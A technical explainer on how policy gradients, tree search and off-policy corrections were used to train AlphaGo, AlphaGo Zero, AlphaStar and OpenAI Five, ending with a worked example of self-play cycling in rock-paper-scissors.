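Go is hard for policy gradients because a typical game has about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each, and the only reward comes at the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo used REINFORCE for one stage of its training, and that stage affected the finished program only indirectly. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat AlphaGo 100–0 and did not use REINFORCE. It trained a network to copy the move probabilities produced by a tree search. Later work showed that this search approximately solves an optimisation problem closely related to policy gradients.

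### AlphaGo's training

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The team first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games on an online Go server. The network predicted the human's move in 57% of new positions, compared with 44% for the best earlier network.

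They then copied this network and improved the copy with REINFORCE. In each batch, the current policy played 128 games against an opponent drawn at random from a pool of its own earlier versions, which kept it from specialising in beating its latest self. Every 500 batches, the current version joined the pool. The update was

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{128} \sum_{i=1}^{128} \sum_t \big(z_t^i - v(s_t^i)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i),$$

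where $z_t^i$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win game $i$ and −1 otherwise, and $v$ is the baseline. Training took 10,000 batches, or 1.28 million games, and lasted one day on 50 graphics processors. Imitation had taken about three weeks on the same number.

DeepMind used a baseline of zero the first time it ran the whole pipeline. The second time, it used the value network from the first run as the baseline, which gave "a small performance boost". One likely reason the gain was small is that closely matched players win about equally often, so the average outcome was already near zero.

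The REINFORCE policy, playing without search, won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulated games per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi. REINFORCE accounts for only part of the improvement, since AlphaGo's own imitation network, also without search, won 55% against Pachi in a separate tournament where Pachi ran four times as many simulations.

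The last stage trained the value network, which predicts who will win from a given position if the REINFORCE policy plays both sides. Training it on complete human games failed at first because successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

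### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo combined these networks in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations of the game one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree of positions examined so far. At every step it takes the move with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions they reached, and $P(s,a)$ is the *prior*, the probability that a policy network gives the move. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as $N(s,a)$ grows, so the search begins with moves that have a high prior and shifts towards moves with a high average evaluation.

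When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, AlphaGo adds it and evaluates it in two ways. The value network predicts the result, and a small, fast policy plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo passes the average of the two back up the tree, updating $Q$ and $N$ for every move along the path. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

### The stronger player was the worse guide

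AlphaGo played better with priors from the imitation network than with priors from the REINFORCE policy, even though the REINFORCE policy beat the imitation network in four games out of five. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. This is plausible, because REINFORCE gives a policy no reason to keep any probability on its second choice, and the search's scoring formula gives moves with low priors only a small bonus. With AlphaGo's constant of 5, after 1,600 simulations, an untried move with a prior of 0.01 gets a bonus of 2, which is large enough to ensure a visit because evaluations lie between −1 and 1. If the prior is 0.0001, the bonus is only 0.02, and the search may never try the move.

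A value network trained on the REINFORCE policy's games worked better in the search than one trained on games from the weaker imitation network. This makes sense because the search uses the value network to estimate who would win under good play.

The finished program therefore learned both its priors and its fast policy by imitating human games, and REINFORCE contributed only through the value network. Silver and colleagues measured how much each part mattered by removing it and computing Elo ratings. A 200-point lead on their scale means winning about three games in four.

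| AlphaGo on one machine, 5 seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without the fast playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Imitation network alone, no search | 1,517 |

Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points. This is a rough upper limit on what REINFORCE added, because a value network trained on the imitation network's games would presumably have recovered part of the loss. Even without the value network, and therefore without policy gradients, AlphaGo was rated 487 points above Crazy Stone, the best rival program.

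The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 relied even less on REINFORCE. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that this version's value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, instead of games between copies of the policy network. DeepMind repeated this process several times, and it became the starting point for AlphaGo Zero.

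### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero's training rule is not a policy gradient, although people often cite the system as a success of policy gradients. Training starts from random parameters and uses no human games. A single network takes a position and outputs the move probabilities $\pi_\theta$ and a value $v_\theta$.

To choose each move in self-play, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations of tree search, which take about 0.4 seconds. The network's move probabilities serve as priors, with some random noise added at the current position so that the search can try any move. The network's value is the only evaluation, without fast playouts. The search then turns its visit counts into probabilities $\pi_{\text{search}}$. For the first 30 moves of a game, these are simply each move's share of the visits, and the program draws its move from them. After that, it plays the most visited move.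 When the game ends, the program stores each position with its search probabilities and the final result $z$, and trains the network to reduce

$$\ell = \big(z - v_\theta(s)\big)^2 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a \mid s) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + c' \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term trains the value to predict the winner. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, which is smallest when the two are equal. The third term, with $c' = 0.0001$, keeps the parameters small to reduce overfitting. A new version of the network replaces the current best version in self-play only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against it.

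The result of the game appears only in the first term, so it has no direct effect on the target for the move probabilities. It changes the network's value estimates, which change later searches, and those searches provide new targets.

### The two updates in one position

Suppose the network gives the three legal moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search finds that C is better than its probability suggested. The average evaluations are 0.06 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.26 for C, and the moves receive 400, 240 and 960 of the 1,600 visits. The table shows the direction in which each method changes the moves' logits, the numbers from which the network computes its probabilities. REINFORCE has a baseline of zero here.

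| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Search probability | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| AlphaGo Zero's update | −0.25 | −0.15 | +0.40 |
| REINFORCE after playing A and winning | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| REINFORCE after playing A and losing | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| REINFORCE after playing C and winning | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.80 |
| REINFORCE after playing C and losing | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.80 |

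AlphaGo Zero's update for each move is the search probability minus the network's probability. Unlike the REINFORCE update, it doesn't depend on which move the program plays or who wins. Move C's evaluation of 0.26 corresponds to winning 63% of games, so REINFORCE makes this good move less likely after more than a third of the games in which the policy plays it.

If the search's evaluations match the average results of the policy's own games, the average REINFORCE update is −0.020 for A, −0.012 for B and +0.032 for C. This update points in exactly the same direction as AlphaGo Zero's, but only because A and B have the same evaluation. It is 12.5 times smaller, and a single game can change the logit of C by 25 times the average amount. AlphaGo Zero gets its less noisy update by doing far more computation per move. Unlike REINFORCE, it needs the rules of the game to work out which position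 follows each move it considers.

### How strong was AlphaGo Zero?

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips against its opponent's 48. The second run trained a larger network for 40 days. The resulting program reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol and 3,144 for the one that beat Fan Hui.

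Without search, the network from the 40-day run had a rating of 3,055. A single pass through it was nearly as strong as the whole program that had beaten a European champion, but 684 points below the one that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero needed search both to learn and to play at a superhuman level.

The 100–0 result does not isolate the effect of the training rule, because the network had changed too. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same games. Switching to a residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers, added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more.

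Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) made a cleaner comparison in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They had independently developed the same idea, which they called *expert iteration*, for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They compared it with AlphaGo's REINFORCE method on a 9×9 board, starting both from the same imitation-trained policy network. Over five runs, expert iteration learned stronger play faster and improved steadily. They attribute the stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so does not overfit to one opponent. Their measure of training time counted only network evaluations, which favours expert iteration because its search also played random games to the end.

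In a separate test, Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the single move that a search chose and another to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received. The two predicted the chosen move almost equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show which alternatives were nearly as good, which also helps a network guide later searches.

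### What the search optimises

The formula for the search score was a hand-designed heuristic. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let $y$ be a set of move probabilities for the current position, and $N$ the number of simulations so far. The problem is to maximise

$$F(y) = \sum_a y(a)\, Q(a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, y), \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

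The first term is the average evaluation of the moves under $y$. The second penalizes $y$ for diverging from the network's probabilities. The divergence takes its arguments in the same order as in TRPO, which limits the divergence instead of penalizing it.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation. Differentiating $F$ with respect to the probability of one move gives

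$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial y(a)} = Q(a) + \lambda\, \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{y(a)}.$$

If $y(a)$ is the move's share of the visits, this is the search score, apart from the 1 in the denominator. Each simulation therefore visits the move whose share would raise $F$ fastest. At the maximum, all the scores must be equal, since otherwise moving some probability from a low-scoring move to a high-scoring one would raise $F$ further. This gives the solution

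$$y(a) = \frac{\lambda\, \pi_\theta(a)}{u - Q(a)},$$

where $u$ is the common score, set so that the probabilities sum to one.

The position in the table is an exact solution for $c = 4.8$. With 1,600 simulations, $\lambda$ is 0.12 and the score of A is 0.06 + 0.12 × 0.5/0.25 = 0.30, the same as the scores of B and C. The penalty weakens as the number of simulations grows. With only 100 simulations and the same evaluations, $\lambda$ would be 0.48 and C's probability would be 0.28 instead of 0.60.

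Visit counts can only approximate this solution, because they are whole numbers and respond slowly when the search discovers a good move. Grill and colleagues therefore replaced them with the exact solution in a smaller version of MuZero. MuZero is AlphaGo Zero's successor and learns a model of its environment instead of receiving the rules. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, the exact solution did much better than visit counts with 5 simulations per move, and the two performed about equally with 24 or more. This is consistent with visit counts approximating the solution more closely as they grow.

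### Is that a policy gradient?

The connection becomes exact if one takes a single small gradient step on $F$ instead of solving the problem. At the starting point $y = \pi_\theta$, the KL penalty has a slope of zero, so only the first term matters, and the step is

$$\sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a).$$

This is one state's term in the policy gradient theorem, with the search's evaluations in place of the policy's true values. AlphaGo Zero goes further by approximately solving the whole problem in each position and then training the network to match the solution. Its evaluations also reflect the better play that the search finds deeper in the tree, whereas the policy gradient theorem uses the results of the policy's own play.

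AlphaGo Zero is a form of regularised policy optimisation, the family that includes TRPO, but its training rule does not estimate the policy gradient. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, use the broader term *policy improvement operator* for any procedure that turns a policy into a better one, and list policy gradients and Monte Carlo tree search as separate examples. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (2019) combines the two, training a policy by following a gradient based on the search's value estimates instead of copying its visit counts. The resulting policies explore less, which may be a drawback when they guide search, given AlphaGo's results with different priors.

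Search does not always improve a policy, either. According to the description of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, which is about rebuilding AlphaGo, the search suggests a "strictly better" action each time. But *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample for a common shortcut, searching only the moves the network rates most probable. Suppose a network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that examines only the two most probable moves earns 0, even though it evaluates both correctly.

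AlphaGo Zero's search works well with many simulations, but it can fail in a similar way when it has too few to try every move. Danihelka and colleagues instead randomly draw the moves to examine, without repeats, and make the final choice by combining each move's random draw with its evaluation. They proved that this choice is, on average, at least as good as the network's policy if the evaluations are correct. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that ordinary tree search also improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough.

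Deep search is also unnecessary in some games. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) combined a regularised policy update with a learned model of the game. Their agent matched MuZero's results on Atari while choosing moves directly from the policy network.

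## How did AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learn from out-of-date games?

AlphaGo Zero improved by copying the results of a tree search. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, had no search to copy and learned from policy gradients instead. Because the games are long, both teams ran thousands at once and updated the policy while they were in progress. This meant estimating the gradient from actions that an older version of the policy had chosen. DeepMind corrected for the difference between the old and current policies with clipped importance ratios, while OpenAI arranged its machines so that the data was rarely more than a minute or two old.

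### Why search was impractical

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. AlphaStar had about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, because one action combines a command, the units that carry it out, a target and the time of the next action. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step. A typical game took about 20,000 steps, over a hundred times as many as a game of Go.

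Players of both games see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. A tree search starts from a known position, so here it would first have to guess what the opponent had out of view. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that learning without a model of the game avoids "the difficulties of search-based methods due to imperfect models". There was also little time to search. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times per second, three times the rate at which AlphaGo Zero's search chose moves in training.

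### Results against people

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games, then used reinforcement learning for 44 days. In 2019 it played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server, and reached Grandmaster level, the highest league, with all three of the game's races. Its final ratings, based on 30 games with each race, put it above 99.8% of ranked players. AlphaStar played on four maps, had to move a camera around the map as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds.

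Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not measure how well AlphaStar would do against opponents who played it repeatedly. The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, quoted in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), could still spot some of its weaknesses.

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. They counted as wins the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without those games, the rate is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

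OpenAI restricted the game more than DeepMind did. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the 117 heroes and none of the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought its items and chose the order in which its heroes learned abilities. OpenAI Five also received all the information visible to its team at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it.

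### How the data gets old

In both systems, machines called *actors* played the game with a copy of the policy, while a *learner* computed gradients and updated the policy. Each AlphaStar agent had 16,000 matches running at once. Its actors fetched new parameters every 10 seconds, and its learner used each stretch of play twice. The learner was therefore updating a policy several steps ahead of the one that had produced the data.

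The product of the importance ratios would correct for the games being out of date, but it varies far too much over hundreds of steps. Without a correction, the learner estimates the gradient as though the current policy had chosen the actions, which biases the estimate.

### V-trace

AlphaStar's correction, V-trace, comes from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, an earlier DeepMind system with many actors and one learner. V-trace limits how large the ratios can be. With $\rho_t$ for the importance ratio and $\delta_t$ for the critic's one-step error, as before, the target for the critic's prediction is

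$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k \Big(\prod_{i=t}^{t+k-1} c_i\Big)\, \hat\rho_{t+k}\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \hat\rho_t = \min(\bar\rho, \rho_t), \quad c_t = \min(\bar c, \rho_t).$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in the stretch of play, and $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$ are the limits, which Espeholt and colleagues set to 1. The policy then moves in the direction

$$\hat\rho_t\, \big(r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - V(s_t)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

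If the data is fresh, every ratio is 1, and the target is the observed rewards plus the critic's prediction for the last state.

The limits $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$ have different effects, and $\bar\rho$ determines what the critic learns. With $\bar\rho = 1$, the critic converges to the value of a policy between the old and current ones. This policy's probability for each action is proportional to the smaller of the old and current policies' probabilities. In the earlier example with two answers, the old policy gave the good answer half the time and the current policy gives it a quarter of the time. The smaller probabilities are 0.25 for the good answer and 0.5 for the bad one, which scale up to 1/3 and 2/3. The critic therefore learns a value of 0.33, between the current policy's 0.25 and the old policy's 0.5.

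The second limit, $\bar c$, controls how much an error at a later step affects the target for an earlier one. A lower limit reduces variance and slows learning, but it does not change the value the critic converges to.

Espeholt and colleagues tested V-trace on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds, and averaged the final scores from each method's three best hyperparameter settings. In a laser-tag game against three opponents, V-trace scored 31.3, while training without any correction scored 5.0. When half of each batch came from a store of older data, V-trace scored 34.5 and uncorrected training scored 2.8. A simpler method, which corrects only the policy's update and only one step at a time, scored 25.4 without the older data and 26.4 with it. This method beat V-trace on two of the five tasks without the older data, but on only one with it.

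Of the limits 1, 10 and 100 for $\bar\rho$, 1 worked best, so in these tasks the lower variance helped more than the extra bias hurt. This may not hold with much older data. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019) describes a case in which V-trace's clipping biases both the value estimate and the policy gradient, and proves that mixing in fresh data reduces the bias. A smaller share of fresh data is enough when the best action is far better than the others.

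### A critic without the correction

V-trace worked less well for AlphaStar's critic. With $\bar c = 1$, the product of the clipped ratios can't grow as more steps are included. If the clipped ratios average 0.9, the product of 50 of them is about 0.005, so an error 50 steps later has almost no effect on the critic's target.

In StarCraft this can happen even when the policy plays almost the same way as before. AlphaStar picks targets on a 256 by 256 grid, and sending a unit to one point or its neighbour usually makes no difference to the game. But an update that moves probability between the two points changes their ratios, and V-trace treats this as a real change in behaviour.

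Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept V-trace for the policy and trained the critic with TD(λ), which applies no correction. AlphaStar does not discount later rewards, so the target is

$$V(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k\, \delta_{t+k},$$

the critic's current prediction plus the GAE advantage. Information about the result now reaches early states faster, but the critic learns the value of the slightly older policy that played the games.

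AlphaStar also reduced the problem in the policy's update by treating an action's type, timing and remaining parts as independent and updating each separately, so a small ratio for one part did not shrink the updates for the others.

### The upgoing update

DeepMind added a second policy update, UPGO, for strategies that pay off only if several good actions follow one another. A player who has never used air units, for example, will at first do worse by building them, because the investment is useless without the skill to control them. UPGO moves the policy in the direction

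$$\hat\rho_t\, \big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \ge V(s_{t+1}), \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The return $G_t$ uses the actual rewards until the first later action that was worse than the critic expected. From that point, it uses the critic's prediction instead. AlphaStar estimates $Q$ from the reward and the critic's next prediction, so the next action is at least as good as expected when $\delta_{t+1} \ge 0$. The UPGO advantage is therefore the action's own one-step error plus the errors that follow it, stopping before the first negative one.

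For example, a game might end in a loss after four actions, for a reward of −1. The first action builds an air base, the second uses it well, the third is a blunder and the fourth loses the game.

| Action | Critic's value before it | One-step error | Advantage from the final result | UPGO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds an air base | 0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Uses it well | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
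| Blunders | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| Loses the game | 0.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Using the final result penalizes all four actions, and using the one-step error penalizes the air base. UPGO credits the first two actions because together they improved the player's position before the blunder.

This makes UPGO biased even with a perfect critic. It keeps good later surprises and drops bad ones, so an average action gets a positive advantage. Some good surprises happen only because the opponent made a mistake. AlphaStar uses UPGO alongside the V-trace update, which does not have this upward bias.

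### How much did each part help?

Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts on one map, with both sides playing the same race. They trained each version against ten fixed opponents from the full training run, so that changing opponents would not affect the comparison.

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| V-trace only | 49% |
| TD(λ) added for the critic | 73% |
| UPGO added as well | 82% |
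| All three, but without the opponent's information for the critic | 22% |

Dropping the correction for the critic added 24 percentage points, so in this game the correction did more harm than the bias it removed. Adding UPGO to the other two methods gained another 9 points, but the test did not measure its effect without them.

The tests also stopped at $10^{10}$ steps, while each learner in the full run processed about 19 times as many, at about 50,000 steps per second for 44 days. The gains may have been smaller or larger by the end of the full run. Because the tests used fixed opponents, it is also hard to say how much each part contributed to the Grandmaster ratings.

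### Why the critic may receive hidden information

During training, AlphaStar's critic received the opponent's observations as well as the player's own. Removing the opponent's observations lowered the win rate by 60 percentage points, a larger drop than from removing TD(λ) and UPGO together.

Letting the baseline use hidden information is fair because AlphaStar uses only the policy when it plays. The baseline argument also still holds. The policy draws its action without the hidden information, so in any given situation, including the hidden parts, the average of $b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's actions is still zero.

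Giving the critic the opponent's observations lowers the variance of the advantage estimates. Suppose the opponent has secretly built a large army, and the player loses after a sensible move. A critic without the hidden information predicts an even game, so the move gets a large negative advantage. A critic that receives the opponent's observations already predicts the loss, so the move gets an advantage near zero.

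A critic that receives only the true state of the game can still cause bias if the learner bootstraps from it. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero, 2021) identified this problem in a common type of actor-critic method. The true state omits what the policy has observed. A player who has scouted the hidden army and one who has not can be in the same state, but the first has a better chance of winning. A critic that receives only the state has to give both the same value.

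The remedy is to give the critic the policy's history too. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) proves that the policy's memory, the network's internal summary of its observations, can replace the full history. In its experiments with a pursuer chasing an evader, this version also learned faster than one with a separate summary of the history. AlphaStar's critic received the player's observations as well as the opponent's, so it was closer to these unbiased designs than to a critic given only the state.

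### Starting from human play and staying near it

A good estimator does not help if the policy never tries a good strategy, and random play in StarCraft almost never produces one. DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 human games by players in the top 22%. This version was better than 84% of ranked players before any reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning then started from this policy, with a KL penalty for moving away from it. In many training games, AlphaStar also received a small reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed the first 20 buildings and units.

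Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each step with Elo ratings, again in the simplified setting.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation-trained policy | 1,020 |
| KL penalty added | 1,400 |
| Rewards for following human strategies added | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning from the human starting point gained only 84 points over imitation. The KL penalty added 380, which on this scale means winning about 83% of games against the version without it. DeepMind's explanation is that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the easier ones and abandons the rest before learning to play them well. The penalty keeps the other strategies in use. AlphaStar's choice of training opponents served a similar purpose.

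The agent rated 149 might have discovered more with longer training, so its rating does not prove that human data is indispensable. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without human games. Its designers rewarded intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, so the policy could learn long before it could win. They also randomised the starting conditions to make it try more varied play.

### OpenAI Five's training

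OpenAI Five used PPO with GAE, with the usual clipping range of 0.2 and $\lambda = 0.95$. It played 80% of its training games against the latest version of itself and 20% against older versions. The main run lasted ten months, with batches of one to three million time steps.

At 7.5 steps per second, $\lambda = 0.95$ puts most of the weight on rewards observed within the next three seconds or so. Credit for anything later depends on the critic, which worked better than one might expect. When Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent with a discount horizon of 6 to 12 minutes instead of 3, it won more games.

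OpenAI then trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Training took two months and about a fifth of the original agent's computation, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the original. The learning algorithm stayed the same, so other changes made during the project mattered a great deal.

### How old can the data be?

In an early design of OpenAI Five, each machine played a complete game before sending its data to the learner. By then the data was several hours and thousands of gradient steps old, and Berner and colleagues found the resulting gradients "often useless or destructive". In the final system, machines sent their data after every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play.

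The learner published a new version of the policy every 32 gradient steps. If version 100 produced the data and the learner is updating version 108, the data has a *staleness* of 8. Berner and colleagues tested the effect of staleness by holding data back in a queue. A staleness of about 8 slowed training markedly, even though the data was only a few minutes old. In the final system, they aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1.

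Waiting for completely fresh data was not worth the delay. A run that trained only on fresh data, and used each sample only once, learned about as much per update as the normal system but took nearly three times as long to reach the same skill.

Reusing data also slowed training. PPO usually makes several passes through each batch, but when OpenAI Five's learner used each sample two or three times on average, training took about twice as long. When it used each sample about six times, the policy stopped improving at a low skill level. Berner and colleagues increased reuse by running fewer games at once, which also made the data less varied, so reuse may not account for the whole slowdown.

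*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) later traced part of PPO's sensitivity to old data to its objective. PPO compares the current policy with a single old policy both to correct for which policy chose the actions and to limit how fast the policy changes. The correction requires the policy that produced the data, but the limit works with any recent policy.

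Suppose the data is several versions old, and the current policy is already 25% more likely to take a good action than the policy that produced the data. If PPO uses the policy that produced the data for both purposes, the ratio starts at 1.25, outside the clipping range, and the sample contributes nothing. If PPO uses a recent policy for both, the ratio starts at 1, but the gradient is biased because that policy did not choose the actions. Hilton and colleagues separated the two:

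$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{recent}}}{\pi_{\text{sampling}}} \min\big(r \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A\big)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{recent}}}.$$

In the example, the factor in front is 1.25 and $r$ starts at 1, so the sample gets the correct weight and PPO can still learn from it.

On the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, both versions of ordinary PPO performed worse with even slightly old data, while the separated version lost little performance until the data was about 8 iterations old. Each iteration had 24 gradient steps, so this data was about as old as the data that slowed OpenAI Five. However, Hilton and colleagues did not test the method on Dota 2, which is much more complex than the Procgen games. The same mismatch between sampling and training also causes problems in training language models.

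### How large should a batch be?

Berner and colleagues also compared batch sizes. Training with batches of 983,000 time steps, eight times the baseline, reached a given skill level in 2.5 times fewer updates. Each update needed eight times as much data and computation, so training used about 3.2 times as much in total. The larger batch can still be worthwhile because it saves time. They estimate that Rerun, which took two months, would have taken five with the smaller batch.

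McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain why larger batches eventually stop helping. The limit depends on the noise scale from the formula of Wei and colleagues, measured here per sample instead of per episode. With $G$ for the true gradient and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of a one-sample gradient, this *gradient noise scale* is

$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G \rVert^2},$$

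where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ adds up the variances of the gradient's components. In the earlier example with two answers, the squared gradient is 0.0352, so the noise scale is 3.0 without a baseline and 1.3 with the mean reward as baseline. A better baseline makes smaller batches sufficient.

The improvement from one step with batch size $B$ and the best step size is approximately

$$\frac{\text{largest possible improvement}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}.$$

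Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, but adds almost nothing when it is much larger. The formula makes the unrealistic assumption that the objective curves equally in all directions, so McCandlish and colleagues compared it with the *critical batch size* found by training at many batch sizes. At the critical size, training needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data.

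| Task | Average noise scale | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | 24,000,000 | Over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

The noise scale predicts the critical batch size to about the right order of magnitude, although it is ten times too low for one-against-one Dota. McCandlish and colleagues estimate the noise scale of five-against-five Dota at 10 million or more, and suspect it is so high because the game's situations are varied. They could not practically measure the critical batch size for five-against-five, so they used OpenAI's actual batch size as a lower bound.

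OpenAI Five beat the world champions, although the gradient estimates used to train it were mostly noise. With a noise scale of 24 million, even a batch of three million steps achieves only a ninth of the largest possible improvement. By Wei and colleagues' formula, an unbiased estimate from such a batch would have a cosine similarity of about 0.33 to the true gradient.

The noise scale also grows during training, since the gradient shrinks as the policy improves while the noise stays about the same. For five-a-side Dota it started at only about 100,000, which probably explains why the eightfold larger batch gave just a 2.5-fold speed-up. OpenAI ran its tests of batch size, staleness and reuse for about a week each, at an eighth of Rerun's scale, and they covered only the early part of training. The formula predicts a 2.5-fold speed-up for a noise scale of about 270,000 and a 7.7-fold speed-up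 for one of 24 million. Berner and colleagues did see larger speed-ups at higher skill levels, but they did not tune the learning rate for each batch size or run the comparison on a policy near the level of the world champions.

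## Does following the gradient work when the opponent is learning too?

The derivation of REINFORCE assumed that the opponent's behaviour does not depend on the policy's parameters. In self-play it does, because the opponent is a copy of the policy. Each update is still meant to raise the reward against the current opponent, but it also changes the opponent, so a policy can keep beating its previous version without becoming harder to beat. AlphaStar's designers dealt with this by choosing its training opponents carefully. More recent programs for the board game Stratego and the online strategy game Generals.io trained only against the current policy and used penalties to keep it varied.

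### Circling in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and trains against a copy of itself. Rock scores 0 on average, because it meets paper as often as scissors. Paper scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and scissors scores 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The gradient therefore shifts probability from scissors to paper. Once paper is common enough, scissors scores the most, and once scissors is common enough, rock does.

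| Current policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Payoff of rock | Payoff of paper | Payoff of scissors | The gradient favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | Paper |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | Scissors |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | Rock |

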